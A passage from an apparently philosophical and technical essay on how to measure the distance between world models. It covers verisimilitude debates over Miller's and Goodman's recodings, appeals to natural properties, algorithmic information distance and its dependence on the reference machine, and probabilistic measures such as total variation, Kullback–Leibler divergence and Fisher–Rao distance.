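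Miller's recoding and Goodman's cause different problems. Introducing "minnesotan" changes what counts as a single condition, and so changes the count of disagreements. "Grue" leaves the list of conditions alone but changes which values at different times count as the same. Anyone counting disagreements must therefore supply the list, and comparing regularity also requires a way to match values across it.

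### Tichý's denial that the forecasts are the same

Miller assumes that "hot, rainy, windy" and "hot, minnesotan, arizonan" mean the same thing. Tichý denied this. He held that a set of basic conditions generates its own space of possibilities, and that a possibility's identity depends on its place in that space. In the cube of heat, rain and wind, "hot, rainy, windy" is next to "cold, rainy, windy". Their supposed translations, "hot, minnesotan, arizonan" and "cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan", are at opposite corners of the cube formed by hot, minnesotan and arizonan. If both translations were exact, the same two possibilities would be both adjacent and not adjacent. At least one translation therefore fails, and Miller has not shown that anything has two distances from the truth.

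The obvious objection is that the weather is the same under either description. Raclavský grants in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude* that whichever of the two sentences is true, the air molecules are moving quickly, water is falling and there is wind. He therefore places the difference in what the sentences mean. He takes a meaning to be a structured procedure composed of concepts, and two procedures can differ even if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. On his account, closeness to the truth depends on what a theory means, what the truth is and which concepts are basic, so which of two theories is closer to the truth can change with the basic concepts without contradiction.

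Raclavský compares this with measuring a length in metres or in yards, where it would be absurd to demand the same number. The comparison is weak on the point that matters, because converting metres to yards multiplies every length by the same factor, so the longer of two planks stays longer, whereas "minnesotan" and "arizonan" put the worst forecast ahead of the best. Miloš Taliga, a defender of Miller, complained that the length example lacks important features of the argument. Raclavský replies in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude Vindicated* that it was only meant to show that units have to be stated.

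The later paper also gives a sharper diagnosis, which goes back to Tichý. If the two vocabularies are independent, no definition links them, so nobody can match a forecast in one with a forecast in the other, and there is no reversal. If "minnesotan" is instead defined as "hot if and only if rainy", we should convert every forecast back into heat, rain and wind before counting mistakes, and again nothing reverses. Raclavský accuses Miller of using the definitions to match the forecasts and then forgetting them when counting mistakes. Graham Oddie, who had developed this charge at length, also argued that reasoning like Miller's must be flawed because it would discredit accuracy, change and confirmation along with closeness to the truth.

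The diagnosis is right that a count needs a list of basic conditions. But it assumes that someone has already said which vocabulary is basic, and Miller asked for a reason to choose one. An agent that compares its old model with its new one may have two vocabularies, each completely defined in terms of the other, and neither marked as basic. Raclavský accepts that no conceptual system is privileged. On his view, the agent can have a distance for each vocabulary, but no further fact determines which distance measures how much its picture of the world has changed.

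Tichý's position has a second problem. Physicists can build classical mechanics on mass and position or on mass and momentum, and his position makes these theories about different possibilities. An agent that rewrote its model only to save computation would then have replaced every proposition in it. Similarly, people who speak of minnesotan weather gather the same evidence as their neighbours and reach the matching forecast, but end up far from the truth where their neighbours are close to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a realist who wants to avoid this has to say that some conceptual frameworks really are better than others.

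### Appeals to the words and senses we have

Goodman's own solution to the grue problem relied on how often people had used each predicate in past predictions. They had used "green" in many and "grue" in almost none, so "green" is better *entrenched*. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but make conflicting predictions, the one with the better entrenched predicates overrides the other. A new word can inherit entrenchment from the older word it derives from, so the rule doesn't forbid all new vocabulary.

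Entrenchment breaks the symmetry, which logic could not do, by appealing to a fact anyone can look up. It works for both kinds of recoding, because our ancestors talked about rain and about green things. But it makes the standard relative to the language a community has used, so a community that had always spoken of grue emeralds would have as much right to its predictions as we have to ours. Goodman accepted this, which fit his view that there are many right versions of the world and no single world behind them. The rule is least helpful in an ontological crisis. An agent that switches from a model of atoms to one of quantum fields needs to know how much its model has changed, and having used the old vocabulary for longer is a poor reason to measure that change in the old terms.

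Quine tried to explain why the record might deserve some trust. In his essay on natural kinds, he argued that people and animals have an inborn sense of which things are similar, and that they need it to learn from experience. Creatures whose sense of similarity led them to bad predictions would tend to die before they reproduced. On his account, that is why green things strike us as alike and grue things don't. Quine knew that this argument relies on biology, and therefore on past inductions, but he thought that philosophy has no firmer starting point than science.

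Natural selection can support only the similarity judgements that affected survival, and Quine held that science replaces even these as it advances. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but a zoologist classes it with the kangaroo. Colour matters in finding food but has little importance in physics. Quine expected mature sciences to replace the general notion of similarity with specific ones, such as matching molecules in chemistry or common descent in zoology. If he was right, an agent that revises its world model will sometimes have to revise its standard of distance as well. The inborn standard is then a reasonable starting point, but it can't determine how large a scientific revision was.

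Peter Gärdenfors gave the appeal to similarity a geometrical form. He holds that concepts lie in spaces whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, brightness or temperature, and that a natural property occupies a *convex* region, one that contains every point between any two of its points. "Green" occupies a convex region in the space of colours. "Grue" occupies the green region before *t* and the blue region afterwards, and together these do not form a convex region in the space of colours and times.

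In the weather cube, this condition admits "rainy" as a property but excludes "minnesotan". One state lies between two others if it is on a shortest path between them. The rainy states form one face of the cube, which is convex. The minnesotan states form two opposite edges, and this set is not convex because "cold, rainy, windy" lies between two of its members without being minnesotan. Only 27 of the 255 non-empty sets of states are convex: the 8 corners, the 12 edges, the 6 faces and the whole cube. If only these count as properties, two states share four properties when they differ on one weather condition, two when they differ on two, and one when they differ on all three. The number of shared properties falls as distance rises, so convexity avoids Watanabe's ugly duckling result.

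But whether a set is convex depends on the dimensions chosen for the space. In the cube of heat, minnesotan and arizonan, the minnesotan states form a face and the rainy states form two opposite edges, so requiring convexity excludes "rainy". The same happens to "green" if the dimensions are time and a quality that ranges over grue and bleen. Gärdenfors supports his choice of dimensions with linguistic and psychological evidence. This is good evidence about human concepts and may be all we need to compare the models of agents who perceive as we do, but an agent with other senses may have other dimensions.

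### Properties that nature supplies

A bolder reply is that the world distinguishes the right vocabulary. David Armstrong held that most predicates, although meaningful, don't correspond to any genuine shared property. He called the genuine properties universals, and thought that they are few and that science has to discover them. Our best guess at them is the predicates of the best fundamental physics, such as "mass" or "electron" or something more remote from experience. If green is a genuine property, or depends on genuine properties in a simple way, then two green things have something in common no matter when anyone examines them, while two grue things may not. Realism of this sort therefore supplies the list of conditions that Miller's recoding removed and the standard for when values at different times are the same that Goodman's removed.

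Theodore Sider extended the idea from properties to the rest of language, including words such as "there is", and described good vocabularies as carving nature at its joints. He imagined a universe filled with fluid, red on one side of a plane and blue on the other, whose inhabitants divide it along a different plane and have words only for the resulting halves. They could describe their two regions truthfully but would miss something about how their world is arranged. The example makes it plausible that a true description can still be a bad one. It is less clear that it proves this to someone who doubts it, because it uses our vocabulary to tell the reader where the colours change.

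The main objection is that we could not know which properties are natural, and so could never estimate a distance. Suppose we know only that it is raining. If heat, rain and wind are the natural properties, "cold, rainy, windy" is closer to the truth than "cold, dry, windy", whatever else is true, because the forecasts differ only about rain. If the natural properties are heat, minnesotan and arizonan, the rainy forecast can be further from the truth. When the weather is hot, rainy and windy, for example, it makes three mistakes in that vocabulary and the dry forecast makes two. Learning facts about the weather therefore doesn't help us estimate the distance unless we know which properties are natural.

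An agent can treat the choice of vocabulary as one more uncertain matter and assign it probabilities. Let $\pi$ be the probability that heat, rain and wind are the natural conditions, and suppose that the only alternative is Miller's vocabulary. When the truth is "hot, rainy, windy", the expected number of mistakes in "cold, rainy, windy" is

$$\pi \cdot 1 + (1 - \pi) \cdot 3 = 3 - 2\pi,$$

while for "cold, dry, windy" it is 2 in either case. The rainy forecast is therefore closer in expectation whenever $\pi$ is more than 1/2. Certainty about the natural properties is unnecessary, but the agent does need evidence that favours some vocabularies over others. If it gave every way of arranging the weather states the same probability, all pairs of different states would again be equally far apart in expectation.

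The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a property's part in genuine causal relations could be evidence that it is natural. Suppose a greenhouse has a heater, a sprinkler and a fan, each of which changes one of heat, rain and wind without affecting the others. In Miller's vocabulary, the sprinkler changes only whether conditions are minnesotan and the fan only whether they are arizonan, but the heater changes whether they are hot, minnesotan and arizonan all at once. People who speak that vocabulary could discover this and describe it in their own words. Similarly, a machine that sorts green stones from blue ones needs only a light sensor, while one that sorts grue from bleen also needs a clock.

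A critic can restore the symmetry by treating the joint operation of all three greenhouse devices as one basic action. That action changes heat but leaves "minnesotan" and "arizonan" as they were, so each of Miller's conditions again has its own action. The natural reply is that the devices are separate, since the heater can break down while the other two keep working. The critic could then redescribe breakdowns, wiring and any further evidence. Logic allows this, as Fitelson observed about the numerical case, where each pair of quantities looks contrived from the standpoint of the other. But the critic, who at first only had to redefine two words, now has to replace a large, connected body of causal knowledge. That seems a reasonable ground for preferring our vocabulary, though not a proof that it is better.

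Even a complete list of natural properties would leave much of the distance undetermined. It wouldn't settle whether a mistake about heat should count as much as a mistake about rain, or how to measure a forecast that allows several states. If the truth is "hot, rainy, windy", the forecast "cold and dry" allows one state with two mistakes and one with three. Their average is 2.5, so this forecast is closer to the truth than "cold, dry, still", which has three mistakes. Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed averaging the smallest number of mistakes in any allowed state with the total across all allowed states. For "cold and dry" these are 2 and 5, which average 3.5, while "cold, dry, still" gets 3, so the order reverses even though the vocabulary hasn't changed.

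Rain and wind are far from fundamental in physics. David Lewis accommodated such properties in the 1980s by letting naturalness come in degrees. On his account, a few properties are perfectly natural, and the others are less natural the longer and more complicated their definitions in terms of those few. "Rainy" would presumably have a very long definition in terms of particles and fields, but "minnesotan" would have a longer one if it had to combine the definitions of "hot" and "rainy". This gives a reason to prefer "rainy" without claiming that rain is fundamental.

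Lewis also warned against measuring simplicity in an unrestricted vocabulary. For any theory, however complicated, we can invent a predicate *F* that applies to everything in the worlds where the theory is true and to nothing in any other world. The theory can then be stated as "everything is *F*". Lewis therefore compared the simplicity of theories only when they were stated in terms of perfectly natural properties, and held that physicists discover the laws and the natural properties together. But a physicist who proposed *F* as a natural property, with "everything is *F*" as the only law, would have the shortest combination of laws and properties, so something other than shortness has to rule it out.

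## Distance as the length of the shortest translating program

Lewis measured the simplicity of a theory in a vocabulary of natural properties. Algorithmic information theory, which began in the 1960s, measures it by the length of computer programs, which requires choosing a programming language instead of a list of predicates. This choice seems to matter much less, because any general-purpose language can imitate any other by adding an interpreter of fixed length. Under this approach, two world models are close if a short program turns each into the other.

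### From program length to a distance

Suppose that every world model is a finite string of 0s and 1s. Choose a reference machine $U$, which is a universal computer that reads a program $p$, with or without a further input $y$, and prints a string. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. The conditional complexity $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when the machine also has $y$ to work from:

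$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}, \qquad K(x \mid y) = \min\{|p| : U(p, y) = x\}.$$

A string of a million 0s has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings.

Programs must be *self-delimiting*, meaning that the program itself determines where the machine stops reading, so no program is the beginning of another. A given program of length $\ell$ begins a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of all infinite bit sequences, and no sequence begins with two different programs. The sum of $2^{-\ell}$ over all programs is therefore at most 1, a result called Kraft's inequality. It limits how many strings can have short programs.

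Conditional complexity is not yet a distance, because it can be small in one direction and large in the other. A very short program turns any string into the empty string by deleting everything, but no short program turns the empty string into a million coin tosses. Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, therefore took the larger of the two directions:

$$E(x, y) = \max\{K(x \mid y),\, K(y \mid x)\}.$$

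They proved that a single program of about this length can translate both ways. The easiest case is two unrelated random strings of $n$ bits each. Suppose a third string has a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Anyone who has either original can use this third string to recover the other, so $n$ bits suffice for both directions. Adding the two conditional complexities would give $2n$ and count the same information twice. For other pairs, the two-way program may have to be longer than $E(x,y)$, but only by an amount that grows like the logarithm of $E(x,y)$.

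$E$ is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality up to a constant. A program from $x$ to $y$ followed by a program from $y$ to $z$ gets from $x$ to $z$, with $c$ extra bits for a fixed instruction to run one and then the other. Adding $c$ to the distance between any two different strings makes the inequality hold exactly, because it adds $2c$ to the route through $y$ but only $c$ to the direct distance. Setting the distance from each string to itself to zero then makes the result a metric.

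### The smallest admissible distance

The information distance also has a claim to be more than one metric among many. Bennett and colleagues call a distance $D$ *admissible* if it is a metric and meets two further conditions. A program must be able to approach its values from above by finding better and better upper bounds, and for every string $x$,

$$\sum_{y \neq x} 2^{-D(x, y)} \le 1.$$

The second condition excludes the distance that puts every two different strings one unit apart, which is the kind of distance that does not change when strings are renamed. Since there are infinitely many strings, an admissible distance must place most of them far from any given string.

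Bennett and colleagues proved that the corrected information distance is admissible and exceeds any other admissible distance by at most a constant, which depends on the other distance but not on the strings. Fix $x$ and some admissible $D$. Because the sum is at most 1, we can give every other string $y$ a code word of about $D(x, y)$ bits such that no code word is the beginning of another. Given $x$, a program that contains the rule for $D$ can read a code word and print the corresponding $y$. So if two models are close under any admissible distance, a short program can translate one into the other.

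The number of bits on which two strings differ is not an admissible distance, because a string of $n$ bits has $n$ neighbours at distance 1. An admissible version must assign a single changed bit a distance of about $\log_2 n$, the number of bits needed to specify its position. For a model a million bits long, that is about 20 bits.

*Properties of Algorithmic Information Distance* (Hutter, 2025) studies the geometry this metric gives the space of strings. By Kraft's inequality, at most $2^r$ strings lie within $r$ bits of any string, but this limit still allows many geometries. Hutter proved that for every finite set of points in Euclidean space, there are long strings whose information distances are proportional to the distances between the points, with an error that becomes negligible as the strings grow. The same holds for every metric on five points, but not for every metric on six.

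The space as a whole is not Euclidean. Hutter's simplest proof uses the four corners 000, 001, 010 and 100 of a cube, with distances measured along the edges. The last three corners are each 2 from one another and 1 from 000. In Euclidean space, no point can be within 1 of all three corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, since even the centre is about 1.15 from each.

Hutter's construction for cubes can reproduce Tichý's distance between weather states. Each of the two values of heat, rain and wind gets its own random string of 1,000 bits, unrelated to the other five, and a state's description joins the three strings that apply to it. A program that translates between two states needs about 1,000 bits for each condition on which they differ, so the information distance is about 1,000 times Tichý's count. But the four strings for rain and wind could equally stand for minnesotan,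 not minnesotan, arizonan and not arizonan, and the information distance would then reproduce Miller's count.

### How far a new machine or encoding can move the distance

Suppose someone prefers a different reference machine, $V$. Because $U$ is universal, it can imitate $V$ once it has read a prefix that identifies $V$. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, writes such a prefix explicitly. If the number of $V$ in a list of all machines takes $\ell$ bits, the prefix takes $2\ell + 1$, because it first has to announce how long the number is. Every program for $V$ therefore becomes a program for $U$ that is longer by a fixed amount. The same holds in the other direction, so there is a constant $c$ such that

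$$|E_U(x, y) - E_V(x, y)| \le c$$

for all strings $x$ and $y$. This is the invariance theorem, and it is the main reason for hoping that program length can supply a standard that is not arbitrary.

A similar argument covers changes of encoding. Let $A$ be a recoding that a program can carry out, and let $K(A)$ be the length of the shortest program that does so. Suppose $p$ turns $y$ into $x$. To turn $A(y)$ into $A(x)$, undo the recoding, run $p$ and recode the result. The program for $A$ is enough for undoing it as well, since the machine can try one string after another until it finds the one that $A$ sends to $A(y)$. The same argument works in reverse, so

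$$|E(A(x), A(y)) - E(x, y)| \le K(A) + c,$$

where $c$ depends only on the reference machine. The information distance thus satisfies the invariance condition from the beginning of the discussion up to an error, and the error allowed is larger for more complicated recodings.

This is why the earlier two-swap proof that an invariant distance can only separate "same" from "different" does not apply to this distance. If one pair of models is 10 bits apart and another is a million bits apart, by the inequality above no short program can perform the swaps that take one pair to the other. The recoding must contain almost a million bits of information about the particular strings it moves.

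The bound is also nearly the best possible, as the weather strings show. Moving from the first vocabulary to Miller's leaves the heat string alone and, if the weather is cold, exchanges each of the other two strings for its opposite. A program for this recoding needs about 2,000 bits, 1,000 for each kind of exchange. "Hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" are about 1,000 bits apart in the first encoding and about 3,000 in the second, so the recoding changes their distance by almost as much as the theorem permits. Miller's reversal therefore still occurs. People who speak of minnesotan weather would need the same 2,000 bits to adopt our notation, which answers an objection that an advocate of information distance could raise, that 2,000 bits is a lot for a change of notation.

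### What a constant permits

The invariance theorem guarantees that a constant exists for each pair of machines, but it puts no limit on its size. Take any two models $a$ and $b$ and build a machine $V$ as follows. Given the program 0, it turns $a$ into $b$ and $b$ into $a$, and does nothing with any other input. If a program begins with 1, the machine hands the rest to the old machine $U$. Then

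$$E_V(a, b) = 1, \qquad E_V(x, y) = E_U(x, y) + 1 \text{ for every other pair } x \neq y.$$

$V$ is as universal as $U$, since it can run every program for $U$ with one extra bit. But under $V$ the distance between $a$ and $b$ is only one bit, however different the two models are.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* uses a machine of this type to show how much complexity depends on the choice of machine. If a coin is tossed a million times, one can build a machine that prints the results when given 0. The shortest program for this string is one bit long on the new machine and, almost certainly, about a million bits long on an ordinary one. Müller notes that such a machine looks unnatural but that the theory treats all universal machines alike.

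The pair-swapping machine can violate the triangle inequality. If $a$ and $b$ used to be a million bits apart, then a slight variant of $b$ is still about a million bits from $a$, although $b$ itself is now close to both. Adding a constant to all distances would fix this only if the constant were nearly as large as the old distance, and the favoured pair's advantage would then be negligible by comparison. A better machine also accepts programs that run one old program, make the swap and then run another old program. The models $a$ and $b$ are then a few bits apart, the triangle inequality holds with a small correction, and all the near variants of $a$ have moved close to those of $b$. Someone who wants a proper metric therefore has to bring the models' near variants together too, but can still choose which two regions of the space to join.

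For any finite set of models and any metric on them with whole-number values, the same trick gives a universal machine whose information distances are proportional to that metric. For the eight weather states, we can write the states as strings in any way and give the machine a table of programs that begin with 0. For each state, the table needs three programs of 3 bits leading to the states that differ from it on one condition, three of 6 bits for those that differ on two, and one of 9 bits for the state that differs on all three. Kraft's inequality leaves enough room for these programs. To run an old program, the user now has to type nine 1s first. The eight states are then 3, 6 or 9 bits apart, in proportion to Tichý's count, and every other distance has grown by nine bits. A different table would produce Miller's count, or any of the other 838 distances that come from renaming the states.

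### Why small refinements fare worst

An additive constant hardly matters when the distance is large. If two models are a million bits apart on one machine and the constant for a second machine is 500 bits, they are about a million bits apart on the second machine too. Müller accepts that this is good enough for many purposes when the strings are long, but adds that physics and artificial intelligence often deal with short ones. When a world model is revised, the length of the translation matters more than the length of the model. Even if both models are a billion bits long, a slight correction to one of them may need only a 20-bit program, and the theorem then guarantees only that the distance on the second machine is at most 520 bits.

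By the invariance theorem, a change that is enormous on one machine is also enormous on another, but the ranking of several modest changes can reverse. The requirement that values change little when the model changes little concerns these modest changes. Making the changes smaller does not help, because two different strings are always at least one bit apart. A sequence of different models therefore never converges, and every way of carrying values from one model to another counts as continuous.

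Constants of this size occur on ordinary machines. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin calculated some of them for a version of the programming language LISP. One of his examples is a short piece of code that reads a string written with every bit doubled and prints the original. It takes 140 bits in the fourth version of *The Limits of Mathematics* and 168 bits in the alternative version. The 28-bit difference comes entirely from two extra pairs of brackets, at 7 bits a character, because the second language requires brackets around a function's name where the first does not. In the book version, the corresponding constant is 469. The number of bits needed to join two programs also varies, from 56 in the fourth version to 140 in the book. Specifying a one-bit change to a million-bit model takes about 20 bits, fewer than those brackets take.

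Even on a single machine, the distance can also be larger for a minor revision than for a drastic one. Suppose a physicist replaces the last 20 decimal digits of a constant with newly measured ones, which might alter no prediction that anyone could check. If the new digits follow no pattern, a program needs about 66 bits to supply them. Reversing the sign of a force might turn every attraction into a repulsion, but the program has to supply only one bit, apart from specifying which part of the model to change.

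### Normalising and computing the distance

A difference of 1,000 bits seems more important between two short models than between two very long ones. The normalised information distance therefore divides by the larger of the two complexities:

$$N(x, y) = \frac{\max\{K(x \mid y),\, K(y \mid x)\}}{\max\{K(x),\, K(y)\}}.$$

Apart from small errors, the normalised distance is a metric with values between 0 and 1. Researchers have approximated it with ordinary file compressors such as gzip. Hutter mentions an evolutionary tree of 24 mammals reconstructed from their DNA and a classification of 52 languages based on translations of the declaration of human rights, both produced without subject-specific knowledge. These results show that compressed length can reveal real relationships in large bodies of data. But the normalised distance still depends on the machine. On the pair-swapping machine,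 the favoured pair has a numerator of 1, so if the models are complex, their normalised distance is close to zero.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a billion bits, which is a contradiction because that string would then have a short program. An agent can still approach the information distance from above by running more and more programs and keeping the shortest translation it finds, although it never learns whether a shorter one exists.

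The normalised distance lacks even this property, since the estimates of its numerator and denominator both fall as the search goes on. Bauwens and Blinnikov (2020) proved in *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated* that no procedure that only lowers its estimate, or only raises it, can end up within a fixed error smaller than 1/2 for all pairs. On a suitable machine, always answering 1/2 keeps the error within 1/2.

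### Letting the machines choose

Müller tried to find a reference machine, or at least a fair average over machines, without relying on anyone's judgment of which machines are natural. The machine that prints a million coin tosses when it reads a 0 can simulate an ordinary machine after reading a single 1, but an ordinary machine has to read all million tosses before it can simulate that one. If unnatural machines are generally hard to simulate, a random process in which machines keep simulating one another should spend most of its time on natural ones.

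After a universal machine reads a bit, it treats the rest of its input as some machine would, so each bit, 0 or 1, leads from one machine to another. At least one of the two leads to a universal machine. A random process can then move between machines by following a bit that leads to a universal one, tossing a coin when both do. If this process had a stationary distribution, meaning a set of probabilities for the machines that another step leaves unchanged, these probabilities could serve as weights. One could then average over all the machines instead of choosing one.

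Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. The proof constructs an endless series of universal machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \ldots$, in which $M_i$ reads $i$ bits and then behaves like $M_{i+1}$ unless all of them are 0. If they are all 0, it returns to an ordinary universal machine. The chance of moving on is therefore 1/2 for the first machine, 3/4 for the second and 7/8 for the third. A process that starts at $M_1$ has a probability of at least

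$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} \left(1 - 2^{-i}\right) \approx 0.2887$$

of following the series forever and never coming back. The long-run probability of every particular machine is therefore zero, which leaves nothing to average with. Müller compares $M_1$ to a computer virus, because each machine in the series mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

Some smaller collections of machines have a stationary distribution. In one of Müller's examples, every machine restarts as the same universal machine whenever a certain word appears in its input, so the process keeps returning to that machine. But someone has to choose the word and the machine, and Müller proved that such a choice can never be unique. If a collection has a stationary distribution, then applying any renaming of strings that a program can carry out to everything its machines print gives a new collection that also has one,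 with the probabilities of the strings renamed accordingly. A collection that already contains the renamed version of each of its machines, for enough different renamings, cannot have a stationary distribution, because infinitely many strings would need the same probability and the probabilities could not add up to 1.

Those results are theorems about one process. Müller also argues, though not as a theorem, that every attempt to remove the constants must fail. He starts from the fact that a string describes something only under an encoding. A physicist might describe the state of a gas by listing the particles' positions before their velocities, or the other way round, and might use various number formats. Switching between two such encodings is a computable renaming of strings, so any supposedly neutral machine has a renamed counterpart that could be called neutral for the same reasons.

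A neutral standard might only have to respect simple renamings, such as listing velocities first, and not complex ones, such as exchanging two arbitrary million-bit strings. But measuring the simplicity of a renaming again requires a reference machine. A defender of this reply would have to show that all reasonable machines agree on which renamings are simple, and the invariance theorem guarantees agreement only about differences larger than the machines' constants. The argument against a neutral standard is therefore convincing if the standard must fix every last bit, but weaker if it only has to exclude machines with a million coin tosses built into them.

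### Very small reference machines

A more practical proposal is to use the smallest universal machine. A machine with an arbitrary pair of complicated models built into it has to store information about that pair, so a limit on size would exclude most such machines. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) make the point for Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that follow a finite table of rules. If we allow only tables up to a certain size, a single bound covers all the constants between the remaining machines.

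Stay's *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* describes several tiny languages that could serve. One of the best known is binary lambda calculus, which the computer scientist John Tromp says in *Binary Lambda Calculus* is meant to give a very simple and concrete definition of Kolmogorov complexity. It is based on the lambda calculus, in which everything is a function. The bits 00 introduce a function, 01 applies one function to another, and a row of 1s followed by a 0 stands for a variable. In *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, Tromp (2006) argues that the small size of its interpreters shows how simple the language is. An interpreter written in the language itself takes 232 bits. The same machine written in C takes 650 bytes, or 5,200 bits, according to Tromp's notes for the IOCCC, a contest for obscure C programs.

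The difference between 232 and 5,200 bits shows that the size of a machine also depends on the language used to describe it. Measuring each machine in its own language doesn't avoid the problem. Müller uses a machine that starts by reading one bit. If the bit is 0, the machine treats the rest of its input as a new program for itself, and if it is 1, the machine passes the rest to another universal machine. Its interpreter for itself is therefore a single bit, 0. If we added the same feature to the pair-swapping machine, its self-interpreter would be 231 bits shorter than the one in Tromp's language, but the machine would still favour its chosen pair.

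A program can also be small because its language has powerful instructions. Chaitin's universal machine takes only 26 characters of LISP, or 182 bits, in the book version of *The Limits of Mathematics*. The course version, with the abbreviations written out, shows that the machine's main instructions are "try" and "eval", which tell LISP to run another piece of LISP. The language already does almost everything a universal machine has to do, and *From Philosophy to Program Size* adds that Chaitin invented this version of LISP for the purpose. The lambda calculus has fewer instructions, but its one basic step replaces every occurrence of a variable with a whole expression, which takes many steps on a machine that can only read and write single symbols.

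Lewis's predicate *F* created the same problem for theories. We can compare two programs by length once the instructions are fixed, but we can't use length to choose the instructions.

Making a language extremely small can even undermine the invariance theorem. Stay discusses a language called Iota, which has only two symbols. One stands for a fixed function, and the other applies one function to another. Iota programs have to form complete trees, so they store data slightly inefficiently, and the waste grows with the length of the data. Iota programs can therefore be longer than those of other machines by more than any fixed constant. Ordinary lambda calculus has a similar fault, and Stay had to design new machines to avoid it.

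Smallness would be a stronger criterion if it led to a single answer. In some classes of model, the predictions determine the smallest model that yields them, but no comparable result singles out a smallest reference machine. A size limit can make it very hard to build in a preference for one pair of complicated models, so some changes will be enormous under any small machine. For small revisions, the agent still needs a convention. If it always used Tromp's language to compare its models, its distances would be consistent with one another, but a second agent that always used Chaitin's LISP could rank the same revisions differently without having made a mistake.

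### A forecast and its opposite

The information distance has another defect, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the machine. It can be small between world models that make opposite predictions. Suppose a world model is a forecast for a million days, with 1 for a rainy day and 0 for a dry one. Swapping every 1 and 0 gives a forecast that disagrees with the original about every day, but a program that turns one into the other only has to flip each bit. The same program works in both directions, and it is as short for a million days as for ten.

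Another forecast might differ from the original on only 100 of the million days, chosen without any pattern. There are about $2^{1468}$ ways to choose those days, and by Hutter's bound at most $2^{1460}$ strings lie within 1,460 bits of the original. More than 99 per cent of these altered forecasts are therefore more than 1,460 bits away. Flipping every bit takes one short line of code in most programming languages, so on any ordinary machine the opposite forecast is much closer to the original than most of these altered forecasts, which agree with it on 99.99 per cent of days. No choice of reference machine can prevent this for all forecasts, because on each machine the distance between a forecast and its opposite stays below a fixed limit, however many days they cover.

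Bennett and colleagues treat a case like this as an advantage. The positive and negative prints of a black-and-white photograph differ at every point, so counting differing bits puts them as far apart as possible. But people see at once that they show the same scene, and the information distance correctly puts them close together. It is also right to put an agent's old and new models close together if the agent has only switched to writing 0 for rain and 1 for dry weather, because it still forecasts the same weather for each day.

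But the pair of strings is the same whether the agent has changed its notation or kept it. The old and new models agree about every day in the first case and disagree about every day in the second. Any rule that takes only the two strings as input must return the same number in both cases. To distinguish a rewritten forecast from a reversed one, the rule also needs to be given what the symbols stand for.

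## Distances between what models predict

Once we know that 1 stands for rain, we can tell a rewritten forecast from a reversed one by checking what weather each predicts. This suggests comparing world models only by the probabilities they give to observations, and ignoring their notation. A rewritten forecast is then at distance zero from the original, and a reversed one is as far away as possible. The comparison doesn't use program length, so the choice of reference machine no longer matters.

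A distance of this kind can be a metric on probability distributions, but on world models it is only a pseudometric.

### Two pairs of coins

A coin with a known bias is about the simplest probabilistic world model. Suppose one pair of models gives heads probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and another pair gives 0.01 and 0.11. The probabilities differ by 0.1 in both pairs. But statisticians often replace a probability $p$ with its log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and the log-odds differ by 0.41 in the first pair and 2.50 in the second. If distance is the difference between parameters, the two pairs are equally far apart when the parameter is the probability, but the second pair is about six times as far apart as the first when the parameter is the log-odds.

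*Total variation* avoids this by using only the probabilities of outcomes. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$TV(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|,$$

which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event. It is a metric and runs from 0 to 1.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is another name for the relative entropy that Halpern and Koller's procedure minimises. In bits, it is

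$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is the average number of bits wasted per observation when someone compresses observations from $P$ with a code designed for $Q$. It is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are the same, but it is not a metric, because it is asymmetric and breaks the triangle inequality. It is 0.117 bits from a coin with bias 0.01 to a coin with bias 0.11, and 0.244 bits in the other direction. From bias 0.5 to bias 0.7 it is 0.126 bits, but the divergences from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 0.7 add up to only 0.062 bits. If $Q$ gives zero probability to something that can happen under $P$, the divergence is infinite.

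The asymmetry fades as the coins get closer. Between biases $p$ and $p + \delta$, the divergence in either direction is about $\delta^2 / (2p(1-p))$ in natural logarithms. The factor $1/(p(1-p))$ is the Fisher information, the quantity in Jeffreys's rule for priors. If we let its square root set the length of each small step and add up the steps, we get the *Fisher–Rao distance*:

$$\int_p^q \frac{dt}{\sqrt{t(1-t)}} = 2\arcsin\sqrt{q} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}.$$

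| | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.01 and 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in bias | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.41 | 2.50 |
| Total variation, one toss | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total variation, ten tosses | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Divergence from first to second, in bits | 0.029 | 0.117 |
| Divergence from second to first, in bits | 0.029 | 0.244 |
| Fisher–Rao distance | 0.20 | 0.48 |

A statistician who works in log-odds finds a Fisher information of $p(1-p)$ instead of its inverse, but her steps are longer by exactly enough to compensate, so she also gets distances of 0.20 and 0.48. The rule does more than the rewriting that Kristiadi and colleagues described, because two people can each start from their own parameters and still agree, as with Jeffreys's rule. For temperature models with the same mean and standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3 degrees, the rule gives a gap of 0.98 between the first two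 and 0.57 between the last two, whether the forecaster works with standard deviations or variances.

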